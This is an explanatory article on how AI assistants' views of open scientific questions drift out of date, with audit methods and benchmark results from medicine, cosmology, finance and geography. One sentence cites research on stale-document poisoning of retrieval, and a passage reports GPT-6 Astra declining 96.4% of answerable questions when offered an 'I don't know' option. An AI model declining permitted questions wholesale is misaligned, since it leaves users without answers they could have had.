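# Revising an AI's range of reasonable scientific positions as evidence accumulates

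## What a range of reasonable positions is, and how it can change

An AI assistant's range of reasonable positions on an open scientific question is the set of answers it presents as credible at a given date. The field's own range changes as evidence comes in. A language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns its range from text written before some date and tends to keep that range until somebody changes it. Revising the range means finding where it no longer matches the field's and then correcting the assistant.

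Research on necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease of premature babies, provides an example of the drift. In 2014, a systematic review by the Cochrane Collaboration concluded that probiotics prevent severe cases and called for a change in practice. The 2023 update rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate and called for further large trials. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) reports that when Mistral 24B, a model released in January 2025, was asked about the treatment, it answered that clinical research supports it and cited the 2014 review.

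The model presented an open question as settled, relying on a document that its publisher had replaced more than a year earlier. Probiotics may well help, and the 2023 reviewers did not conclude otherwise.

### Correct answers, reasonable answers and the window

The usual vocabulary for this comes from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, who wanted to define what it would take for a language model to serve people who disagree. For a question x, they call an answer correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if nearly everyone would accept it whatever their background. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. (Developers may bar some answers on other grounds, such as safety.) The window is then the set of all reasonable answers:

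W(x) = {y ∈ Y : (x, y) ∈ R}

Y is the set of all possible answers, and R is the set of question-answer pairs that count as reasonable. R is called the Overton window, a term from political science for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

The political term refers to a window at a particular time, which the formula leaves out. For science it helps to include the time and write W_t(x), the window at time t. The 2014 reviewers thought the probiotics question had a correct answer. By 2023, that answer was still reasonable, but so was the position that it is too early to tell. The lag is the time between such a change in a field and its appearance in an assistant's answers.

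Sorensen and colleagues also define several ways for a model to be pluralistic, two of which are relevant here. A model has Overton pluralism if its output covers the whole window, M(x) = W(x), for instance by giving every reasonable answer in one reply. It has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as some chosen population does.

The question of why the expansion of the universe is speeding up illustrates the difference. Physicists call the unknown cause dark energy. The textbook candidate is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space whose density never changes. Its main rival is a dark energy that varies over time, and some physicists would rather change the theory of gravity. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 1,675 readers of *Physics Magazine* and members of the American Physical Society in the summer of 2025.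 *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi, 2025) describes a smaller poll on the same topic, taken at a Copenhagen conference a year earlier.

| Most likely cause of the acceleration | Conference, 2024 (77 answers) | Magazine, 2025 (1,675 respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmological constant | 38% | 24.0% |
| Time-varying dark energy | 16% | 25.9% |
| Some other modification to gravity | 17% | 13.0% |
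| An effect of quantum gravity | 12% | 12.9% |
| Other | 8% | 9.3% |
| No opinion | 10% | 15.0% |

An assistant with Overton pluralism would put all four named explanations into one reply. If a thousand people each asked for a one-line answer, an assistant with distributional pluralism, matched to the 2025 respondents, would tell about 259 of them that dark energy varies and 240 that it is constant, and would give 150 no opinion. This suits someone who wants to simulate a survey, one of the uses Sorensen and colleagues have in mind. But a researcher who wants to know the state of the question would get only one position, chosen at random.

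The result also depends on which population the developer chooses to match. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* describes a *Nature* survey in which almost half of the experimental physicists favoured the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, compared with 33% of the theorists. For many questions, nobody has surveyed any population. Overton pluralism is therefore the more useful aim for research assistance, with each position's share of support kept as information about it.

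### When evidence and support disagree

An answer can come to count as reasonable because evidence supports it or because people agree with it. Evidence and agreement may be hard to tell apart on a moral question, but in science an answer quite often has one without the other.

Dark energy was once a position with some evidence and almost no supporters. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) recounts how the cosmologist Joshua Frieman spent the mid-1990s working on the idea that the universe needed some "missing energy" to make sense. When Frieman and a colleague planned a workshop on it in 1997, a few dozen people signed up. Early in 1998, two teams announced that some unknown repulsion was driving distant exploding stars away, and many more people wanted to come. A range of reasonable positions based on a 1997 opinion poll would probably have left out the answer that the field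 adopted within months.

Positions with support but no evidence are just as easy to find. In the 2025 survey, 8.9% of respondents attributed the life-permitting values of the physical constants to an intelligent designer. Few physicists would treat that share as evidence for a designer, but the agreement test as worded can exclude the answer only if it is read as requiring a larger following.

The two can also fall out of step in time. Afshordi and colleagues think the strong showing of time-varying dark energy may owe something to DESI, a survey that maps millions of galaxies and whose results had recently hinted at such a change. The evidence has since moved again: according to Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026), a later result shifted part of it back towards a constant. Opinions from the summer of 2025 cannot reflect that. Anyone who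 maintains a range therefore needs to note, beside each position, whether evidence or a following put it there, and as of when. (How much of either should suffice is a matter of thresholds.)

Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn window can lead a model into false balance, which means giving a weak position the same standing as a strong one because both are on the list. They recommend stating the support or certainty for each answer, although they add that the models of 2024 were poor at this. For example, a list of four explanations for dark energy makes quantum gravity look equal to the cosmological constant, unless the list also shows that quantum gravity had about half as much support.

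The same figures also help to avoid the opposite mistake, which is to treat the leading position as a consensus. Afshordi and colleagues explicitly distinguish "most popular" from "consensus". Even the leading explanation of the acceleration had the support of only about a quarter of respondents, and cosmic inflation, often presented as the standard account of the early universe, had 50.8%. However, the share of people who hold a view doesn't measure how certain it is. A poll of paediatricians therefore could not replace the reviewers' own label for the probiotics question, "low to moderate certainty".

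### The kinds of revision

The range widens when a position enters it and narrows when one leaves. A position can also stay in the range but be given more or less weight. If one answer becomes correct in Sorensen and colleagues' sense, the range closes, but it can reopen when later evidence undermines that answer.

The range of positions on dark energy has changed in most of these ways. After 1998 the cosmological constant became the standard answer, and the data agreed with it for two decades. Frieman told UChicago News, in *Is dark energy evolving?*, that researchers "almost gave up on that question" of whether dark energy changes, until the first hint in over 20 years that it might. Between the two polls in the table, support for the time-varying answer rose from 16% to 26% and support for the constant fell from 38% to 24%. This is an example of reweighting, but the polls reached different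 people and the first was tiny, so the size of the shift means little. The case against the constant had grown stronger again by November 2026. Quanta Magazine reported that the final results of the Dark Energy Survey, a 20-year project, do not quite fit the leading theory. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected.

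A range of reasonable positions closes most cleanly in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was open until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude models proved it. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the length of the computer-checkable version as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. The Lean community has verified the proof, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Verification is enough to establish the answer, so the range closed without a survey of expert opinion. An assistant trained on earlier text will still call the question open. Mowshowitz describes a forecast in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window. Claude later recognised that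 its worst mistake was failing to treat the question itself as a hint that a proof might already exist.

In medicine, settled questions reopen often enough that researchers can count the cases. Vladika and colleagues found 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, and on 512 of them the verdict changed between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". On 237 questions, an inconclusive verdict became definite. On 160, nearly a third of the changes, a definite verdict became inconclusive, as with probiotics. The other 115 switched between supported and refuted. A maintainer who watches only for open questions being settled will miss many of these changes.

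Revisions also often change the details of a position rather than add or remove a whole one. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,709 changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines into 12 types. Additions were the largest group, with 541. Most of the rest altered something that already existed, such as a dose, a threshold, the strength of a recommendation, or the patients it applies to. If a guideline restricts a treatment to older patients, recommending it falls outside the range for younger patients but stays within the range for older ones.

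Changes in the strength or certainty of a recommendation may be harder for a model to incorporate than additions. Zeng and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, both the old recommendation and the evidence from the new guideline. Outdated content remained in 10.7% of its answers where the strength or certainty had changed, compared with 3.0% where the guideline had added something new.

### Where a model's views come from, and where to change them

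A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, across trillions of words of text. Nobody enters facts or opinions one at a time, so the model's parametric knowledge, meaning whatever it can state without looking anything up, is a by-product of learning to predict text. Claims that are repeated often in the text tend to leave a stronger trace in the weights.

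Older claims have had more time to be repeated. Vladika and colleagues could check this for one model, OLMo 2, because its developers publish the training text. They searched that text for the title of each Cochrane review and found that the average number of mentions fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. This fits the idea that models keep giving old verdicts simply because those verdicts appear more often in the training text. Frequency can't be the full explanation, though, since OLMo 2 matched the current verdicts slightly better than the outdated ones.

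A model's training text ends at a date called the training cutoff. Llama 3.3 was released in December 2024 with a stated cutoff of December 2023, so it was already a year behind at release. A model's knowledge is also incomplete for the period just before the cutoff. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy declines gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the cutoff.

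Developers then tune the model on example answers and on people's ratings of its replies. This affects how the model presents a question, including whether it picks one answer or lists several. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* compares models before and after such tuning and finds that tuned models give longer replies, combining in one response what the untuned model would have spread over several. This tuning moves a model towards Overton pluralism, but the positions still come from the same old text, so a broad answer can be out of date.

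Tuning can also hide how old a model's view of the evidence is. Across 16,501 medical questions, GPT-4o mentioned Cochrane in two answers, while Mistral 24B mentioned it in 783. GPT-4o mostly referred to unnamed "studies", which Vladika and colleagues attribute to its final tuning. Mistral's answer on probiotics was wrong about the state of the evidence, but it named a review from 2014, so a reader could notice the date.

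Developers can make a revision in the model's weights, in the documents it reads before it answers, or in its written instructions. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the ways to change the weights. Developers can continue the original training on newer text, which takes a great deal of computing. They can also fine-tune on a smaller set of examples chosen for the purpose, or use knowledge editing, which aims to alter the model's behaviour on a particular point without changing the rest.

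Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a question comes in, a program searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's input. Vladika and colleagues tried the simplest version on the 512 changed questions, using only the abstract of the top search result from PubMed, the main database of medical papers. Scores against the current verdicts rose by 3 to 16 points for the five models they tested, but the best score was still only 42 out of 100. The search can also return outdated documents. *Facts Fade Fast* recommends ranking documents by recency, and *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) examines cases in which an outdated document makes a model give a wrong answer to a question it gets right on its own.

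An assistant's operator can place written instructions ahead of the user's question. These can state today's date, list the current positions on a topic, or tell the model to prefer newer evidence. They are the quickest thing to change, but perhaps the least effective. When Zeng and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the revised evidence, the share of answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%. The share that incorporated the whole revision rose from 58.5% to 59.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

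## Finding out how old a model's picture of a field is

Before correcting an assistant's range of positions, a maintainer needs to know how far it lags behind the field. It is safer to measure this with questions whose answers changed on known dates than to rely on the training cutoff that the developer publishes. These questions show the model's effective cutoff, the date up to which its knowledge of a subject actually extends. Researchers who test models against dated facts find that some have less knowledge than the published date implies and others have more. Many models also give an older answer even though they have learned the newer one.

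### Why the stated cutoff is a poor guide

Developers publish cutoffs to warn users when answers become unreliable, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out. The date may cover only the main stage of training, and the human ratings that developers collect afterwards can let in newer facts. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, normally denied knowing about anything later. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. (It may have guessed, since the press was already discussing a visit in October.)

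Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, estimate the date from a model's answers. They took about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and kept 1,713 by hand. The aim was to keep questions that nobody could reliably answer before the event, such as the date of an actor's death. Each model under test answers all of them without looking anything up, and another model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 for agreement with the right one. An algorithm called PELT then goes through the scores in date order and looks for points where the average shifts. In its usual form, it chooses the breaks that minimise

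C(segment 1) + … + C(segment m + 1) + βm

Here m is the number of breaks, C measures how much the scores vary within a segment, and β is a penalty for each extra break, which stops the algorithm from reacting to every wobble. Three of the results show how far apart the available dates can be:

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Breaks found by LLMLagBench |
|---|---|---|---|
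| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |

GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 ten months before its stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's score averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's developer trained it in stages, with patchier coverage of the later period.

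That may be right, but the February 2023 break is suspicious. At least eleven of the models they tested, from nine developers, have a break on either 19 or 26 February. Nine companies are unlikely to have changed their training data in the same week. They may all have relied on a source of web text that thins out around then, or the benchmark's questions may get harder at that point.

Asking a model for its own cutoff works badly. All three models in the table gave a date earlier than their stated cutoff, by almost three years for GPT-OSS-120B. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tests this kind of self-knowledge on 2,226 dated financial facts by comparing how often models answer correctly with how often they claim to know the answer. It concludes that models don't know which of these facts they know.

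The newest models have been through a similar test. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, wrote 9,000 multiple-choice questions about Chinese and American finance, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. PELT describes any decline as a series of steps, even if it was really a slope. Li and colleagues instead fit a curve that allows for a slope:

accuracy(t) = h for t ≤ S
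accuracy(t) = h − (h − l)(t − S)/(B − S) for S < t < B
accuracy(t) = l for t ≥ B

The model's accuracy stays at a high level h until month S, then falls in a straight line to a low level l in month B, called the boundary. The boundary came two months after the stated cutoff for GPT-6 Astra and four months after it for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, it came in the month of the stated cutoff.

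A match of this kind offers limited reassurance, because the boundary marks the end of the decline in accuracy. Haiku 5.5's accuracy started to fall in October 2025, eight months before its boundary of June 2026. A maintainer who wants to know when the decline starts should look at S.

Errors in the other direction also persist in recent models. In *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, Shankar (2026) gave models an eight-way quiz on events from Wikipedia's pages for each year. Claude Opus 5, which has a stated cutoff of May 2026, seemed to have no more knowledge than models with a January 2026 cutoff. Shankar presents all the dates as estimates, but found the same gap with questions about software package versions.

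Even a well-measured cutoff applies only to the subject of the questions used to measure it. Li and colleagues found that Haiku 5.5's cutoff was March 2026 for market movements, June for industries and August for economic policy. A date derived from news or share prices could be far off for neonatal medicine, so each field needs its own test.

### An audit by dated questions

The following procedure combines the methods of the studies in this area.

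1. Collect questions whose accepted answer changed on a known date, and record the old answer, the new answer and the document behind each. Successive versions of a review or a guideline are the easiest source. Add some questions whose answer stayed the same over the period.
2. Turn off search and other tools, and remove any instructions that contain recent facts. Ask each question several times, shuffling the options if it is multiple choice.
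3. Ask every question in two forms, one plain and one that begins "As of" followed by the current month and year.
4. Count new answers, old answers, other answers and refusals separately. If a reply contains more than one position, record them all and their order.
5. Group the questions by the year in which the answer changed, and plot the shares of new and old answers for each year.

If a model gives the new answer less often and the old answer more often for recent changes, it is still giving the earlier view. If it gives the old answer about as often but refuses or makes unrelated errors more often, it probably hasn't learned enough about the topic to give either view. Accuracy would fall in both cases, so a single accuracy figure can't distinguish them.

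The instructions in step 2 matter because developers sometimes include news in them. According to Paleka and colleagues, the standing instructions for Anthropic's Claude app included the fact that Donald Trump took office in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Someone auditing the model through the app would wrongly attribute that knowledge to its training.

Step 3 comes from a study of geography. On 1 July 2025 a reform reduced Vietnam's 63 provinces to 34, and many communes became part of a different province. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) asked 67 models which province various communes are in. At least 20 of the models knew about the reform, in the sense that they named the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reform. When the question didn't mention it, 14 of those 20, including GPT-6, gave only the new province in at most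 11% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 52%.

Putting a date in front of the question often changed the answer, and six models then gave the new province every time. Phan and Nguyen note that an auditor who asked only plain questions would report that most of these models lacked information about the reform, while one who mentioned the reform would overstate how current ordinary users' answers are.

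The date has to go in the question itself. Phan and Nguyen also put today's date in the standing instructions of 12 models with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Ten of the models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of cases. Some of these answers may reflect a literal reading of the question, which named a district that no longer exists. But several models kept giving the old province even when the question used only a commune's current name.

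Including a date in the question can also make a model change correct answers. When given a date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 moved some communes that the reform had left in place into a neighbouring province, and their accuracy on unchanged communes fell by 18 to 21 points. An audit therefore needs questions whose answers have not changed. Mentioning the reform distorted the results in another way. MiniMax-M3 gave no new provinces when asked plainly but got 43% right once the question mentioned a reorganisation, apparently by guessing which neighbours had merged. An auditor in science should likewise avoid asking whether "the recent change in the guidelines" affects a treatment, since the wording reveals that there was a change.

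The two forms of each question, taken together, can be read like this:

| Plain question | Question with a date | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Old answer | Old answer | The model has not learned the change |
| Old answer | New answer | It has learned the change but defaults to the old answer |
| New answer | New answer | It is up to date on this question |
| Right answer to an unchanged question | Wrong answer | The date is making it guess, so its other dated answers count for less |

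It helps to ask about details as well as the main change. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 all named the successor of every abolished province. But when asked which new commune an old one had joined, they were right in only 40% to 65% of cases, even when the reform was mentioned. A model might similarly name a new guideline and still give the old dose.

Refusals need their own column because models differ greatly in how readily they refuse. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the same 1,800 questions with and without an "I don't know" option. Without it, the model got 53.8% right. With it, the model declined 96.4% of the time, and counting those refusals as wrong would give an accuracy of 3.5%.

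Recording every position in a reply, as in step 4, is particularly useful for checking a range. Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone in only 2% of its answers to the plain question, but it mentioned the new province in 86%, usually by giving the old one and adding that it had changed. A rule that accepts only the new answer would count replies that give both as failures. For an open scientific question, a reply that includes the newer position is much better than one that leaves it out, and the order of the positions shows which one the model treats as the main one.

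### Results from medicine

Medicine has the largest collections of dated questions. Vladika and colleagues built one, MedRevQA, from the abstracts of 16,501 Cochrane reviews published between 2000 and January 2024. GPT-4o mini turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. Two annotators checked a sample of 100 and agreed with 95% of the questions and 92% of the verdicts. They also checked every verdict in MedChangeQA, the subset of 512 questions whose verdict changed.

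Eight models answered from memory. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which are lowered by both missed and wrongly given verdicts. The first score uses the old verdicts as the answer key, and the second uses the current ones.

| Model | Score against old verdicts | Score against current verdicts | Share of answers giving the old verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
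| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |

Six of the eight models matched the old verdicts better than the current ones. Extra training on biomedical papers, including the Cochrane abstracts, did not make PMC-LLaMA or BioMistral more current.

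The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that picked one of the three verdicts at random would match the old one about 33% of the time. A habit of favoring one verdict could also produce any figure in the column. A model that always answered "not enough information" would match the old verdict on 237 of the 512 questions (46%) and the current one on 31%. A model that always answered "supported" would match 30% of the old verdicts and 43% of the current ones. Llama 3.3 may therefore seem more up to date because it has newer knowledge or just because it tends to answer "supported".

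The explanations that the models gave with their verdicts are better evidence of outdated knowledge. Vladika and colleagues read many of these explanations and report that references to outdated studies were the most common reason for a wrong verdict, though they don't give a count.

Guan and colleagues reduced the problem of guessing by offering more options. For TempoMed-Bench, they linked successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic into 3,411 chains. Where both full texts were available, they had language models extract and check the recommendations that had changed. This gave 721 questions, each with the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible but wrong ones and "I don't know".

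GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 54.9% and 25.3%. All 14 models chose the current recommendation more often than the outdated one, usually by a wide margin. GPT-5's errors leaned toward the outdated option, which it chose about ten times as often as either of the wrong ones.

The contrast with the Cochrane results may come partly from the wording, because the TempoMed-Bench questions state the year of the guideline and the Cochrane questions have no date. If these models behave like those in the Vietnamese study, naming the year would bring out newer knowledge that they don't use when a question is undated. As far as these studies show, nobody has asked the same models the same medical questions with and without a year.

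When Guan and colleagues grouped the results by the year of the current guideline, the gradual decline was roughly linear. The overall trend is more reliable than the result for any single year, because 721 questions over 19 years is an average of only 38 a year. At 70% accuracy, a sample of 38 has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

The models were much worse at recalling what earlier guidelines had said. When Guan and colleagues changed the year in the question to that of the older version, accuracy dropped to between 25% and 54% of its level for the current version. They also asked models whether they agreed with an old and a new statement as of each year from 2000 to 2026. A model that knew the history would switch from the old statement to the new one in the year of the update. GPT-5 did this in 3.6% of cases, and in 78% its answers flipped back and forth without any pattern.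 An auditor therefore has to take the field's old answers from the documents rather than from the model.

Giving the models search tools helped less than one might expect. Guan and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to two systems that let a model search the medical literature, ToolUniverse and Biomni:

| Model and tool | Accuracy on current guidelines | Accuracy on earlier guidelines |
|---|---|---|
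| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

The models score higher on their own here than in the main results, apparently because this comparison leaves out refusals and invalid answers. The largest gain, 14 points, was on earlier guidelines. On current ones, two of the four combinations did worse than the model alone. In one failure Guan and colleagues examined, the system had found the right guideline, but a web search added other documents that conflicted with it. An assistant with search still needs to be audited both with its tools off, to date the model's knowledge, and with them on, to see what users get.

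A study of COVID-19 treatment, *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*, did find a sharp change in accuracy. It tested models with 363 questions about recommendations that changed between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's guidelines. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3, whose training data probably included the newer version, all scored above 90%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, whose data ended too early to include it, scored significantly lower.

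The study attributes the difference to the date of the training data rather than the size of the model. However, the two older models are also weaker in general, so the comparison can't fully separate age from ability. The study also doesn't contradict the gradual decline in TempoMed-Bench, because it compares several models on one change that the press and medical journals covered intensively. TempoMed-Bench follows each model across hundreds of changes, many of them obscure.

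All the models in these medical studies are older than the best ones of late 2026, so the percentages don't necessarily apply to current assistants. Newer results from finance and geography suggest that recent models have information about more recent events but may still default to old answers. Phan and Nguyen tested 13 versions of Claude. The four oldest lacked information about the Vietnamese reform. The nine later ones had it, but only Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 gave just the new province more than 10% of the time when asked plainly.

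### Do older views win because they are repeated more?

Repetition is the usual explanation for the lag. Counts of titles in OLMo 2's training text fit that explanation, and Guan and colleagues suggest the same cause for their declining line.

Independent evidence indicates that models follow the frequencies in their training text quite closely. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models the opening "In [year] there" and checked whether the next word was in the past tense. The first year for which "is" or "will" is more likely than "was" shows what the model implicitly treats as the present. For 13 models not tuned as assistants, this year was within 0.85 years of the true training cutoff on average. In OLMo 2, the choice of tense closely matched how often each tense followed that phrase in the training text.

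The same study shows that counting how often each year appears in the training text is not enough to determine a model's implicit present. The most frequently mentioned year in OLMo 2's training text was 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second, but the model's implicit present was 2021 or later in both. The implicit present also moved forward two years when training switched to the second stage, which used a smaller and more carefully chosen set of text. It probably depends on how often a particular claim appears in a particular context, and a modest amount of newer text late in training can outweigh a lot of older text.

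The medical evidence for repetition is weaker than it looks. The title counts cover only OLMo 2, which leaned towards the current verdicts anyway. They are also averaged by year, so they don't show whether the model gave the old verdict on the questions where the old review appeared more often than the new one. Cochrane updates often keep the title of the review they replace, so a search for that title finds both.

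Across all of MedRevQA, the average score for every year after 2016 was lower than for any earlier year. This could be because models have seen less about recent topics, or because they have seen older verdicts repeated more often than the current ones. The Cochrane data mostly fit the first explanation, which is less worrying. Of the 16,501 reviews, 12,122 never had an update, so most questions had no earlier Cochrane verdict to crowd out the current one.

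Crowding out does seem to happen in the Vietnamese results, but it affects which answer the model gives first. Phan and Nguyen cite similar findings by Hossain and colleagues (2026), who tested four models on changes of office holder. In 4% to 10% of the cases they kept, the model favoured the earlier holder although it could still produce the later one. Adding a one-line date brought back the later holder in 61% to 81% of these cases. This fits the idea that repetition sets a model's default answer while the newer fact remains available. Phan and Nguyen did not measure the training text, so for their models the link to repetition is a guess.

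Other causes could produce the same curve. Shankar attributes the smooth decline in the news quizzes to two of them. Models are trained on less text about the last months before their cutoff, because people keep writing about those months long afterwards, and they can predict some of what happens next. Prediction may be even easier in medicine, since a 2025 guideline rests on earlier trials that may be in the model's training data. That would help explain why accuracy doesn't collapse at the cutoff.

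Recent questions may also be harder. Li and colleagues checked for this by giving the same questions to four older Qwen2.5 models, which came out before the events they were asked about, so their training data could not contain the answers. Between the first and last four months of the test period, accuracy fell by 50.2 points for GPT-6 Astra, 10.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.9 for the older models. Harder questions could therefore account for over a third of Gemini 3.8 Flash's decline.

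The check can show that recent questions are harder to guess, but not that they concern more obscure facts. The older models scored close to 25%, which is what guessing gives with four options, and a model that is already guessing can't do much worse. To control for obscurity, an auditor can match old and recent questions for prominence, for example by how many articles cited each guideline in its first year.

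## Establishing what range a field holds today

A question whose answer changed on a known date can show how old a model's knowledge is. An open question has several acceptable answers, so checking a model's response requires a reference range, which is a dated list of the positions a field holds, compiled from sources outside the model. No single source provides such a list. Reviews, guidelines, surveys and citation records reflect changes at very different speeds, and each omits some researchers' views.

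### Compiling the list

The question has to be narrow enough that different answers to it conflict. "Do probiotics work?" is too broad, but "Do probiotics prevent severe necrotising enterocolitis in very premature babies?" will do. The maintainer then collects candidate positions from at least two kinds of source, merges those that differ only in wording, and writes an entry for each. An entry for the view that probiotics prevent severe cases would list the grounds (pooled trials), the reviewers' certainty (low to moderate), the source (Cochrane's 2023 update) and two dates.

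One date is the day the maintainer last checked the entry, and the other is the day the evidence behind it ends, which for a review is the date of its last literature search. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* examines 300 reviews indexed between 2009 and 2011 and finds a median of 8.0 months between the last search and publication, with a maximum of almost four years. Ninety percent of the reviews gave the search date in the full text, but only 47% gave it in the abstract, so a program that reads only abstracts will often find only the publication date.

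Old versions of the list are worth keeping, because comparing a model with several of them shows which date it fits best.

### How fast each source registers a change

| Source | When a change shows up | What or whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | As soon as somebody runs one | People outside the sample, and answers missing from the form |
| Systematic review | Often years later, at the next update | Questions without comparable studies |
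| Continuously updated review | Soon after new studies appear, while a team maintains it | Topics that no team has taken on |
| Guideline | Up to two years after work on an update begins | Views the committee rejected, and practice in other countries |
| Textbook or expert overview | Ten years or more in the best-documented cases | Trials the author has not read or pooled |
| Citation pattern | Once later papers have had time to cite the new work | Papers the search terms miss, and very small camps |
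| Replication record | Once somebody has repeated the study | Claims that nobody has tried to repeat |

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question by a stated method. Researchers have measured how systematic reviews go out of date more carefully than they have for the other sources. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) followed 100 reviews of medical treatments published between 1995 and 2005, looking for the first sign that each needed updating. One sign was new trial data that changed whether a main result was statistically significant or changed the size of the effect by at least half. Other signs included new information about harm.

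Half of the reviews had such a sign within 5.5 years of publication, 23% within two years, and 7% by the day they were published. Signs appeared fastest in reviews of heart and circulation treatments, at 2.7 times the rate for other topics. Only 4% of reviews had a sign within one year of their last search, and 11% within two. A maintainer can therefore rely fairly safely on a review whose search is less than a year old, at least in fields that move at the pace of medicine around 2000.

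Reviews go out of date faster in heavily published fields. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites an estimate that they stay current there for a median of just under three years. In one of its examples, a new search three years after a review of animal models of nerve pain returned 11,000 publications to screen. Living summaries, which a team updates continuously with the help of software, are meant to avoid such backlogs.

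Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, found that Cochrane had never updated 64.3% of 8,477 reviews. Among those it had updated, the median interval between versions was 57.2 months. New reviews were also slow, taking a median of 25.7 months from published plan to finished review.

An old review may still be correct, because there may be no new studies. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes* cites findings that only 3% to 9% of Cochrane updates change the results and conclusions. In the MedChangeQA data, a third of the questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once changed verdict. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of updates and the second compares verdicts over a question's whole history. A verdict can also change from "supported" to "not enough information" without any change in the numbers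 if reviewers soften "is effective" to "may be effective".

Redoing every review on a fixed schedule would be wasteful, so a maintainer needs a way to tell when a review may need updating. Shojania and colleagues (2007) offer one in an appendix, which defines a "pivotal" trial as one that has at least three times as many participants as the previous largest trial or that appeared in one of five leading medical journals. The size rule is easy to adapt to other sciences, but the journal rule would work badly in fields like machine learning, where important results often appear as preprints or company reports.

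Guidelines turn evidence into recommendations, which makes them the closest thing to an official range, but they are slow to produce. The German-speaking countries' societies for blood and cancer medicine named the experts for a new guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of blood cancers, in February 2024 and published it in October 2025. For those twenty months, the official position was still the one from 2021, although the experts were already working on confidential drafts of the new guideline.

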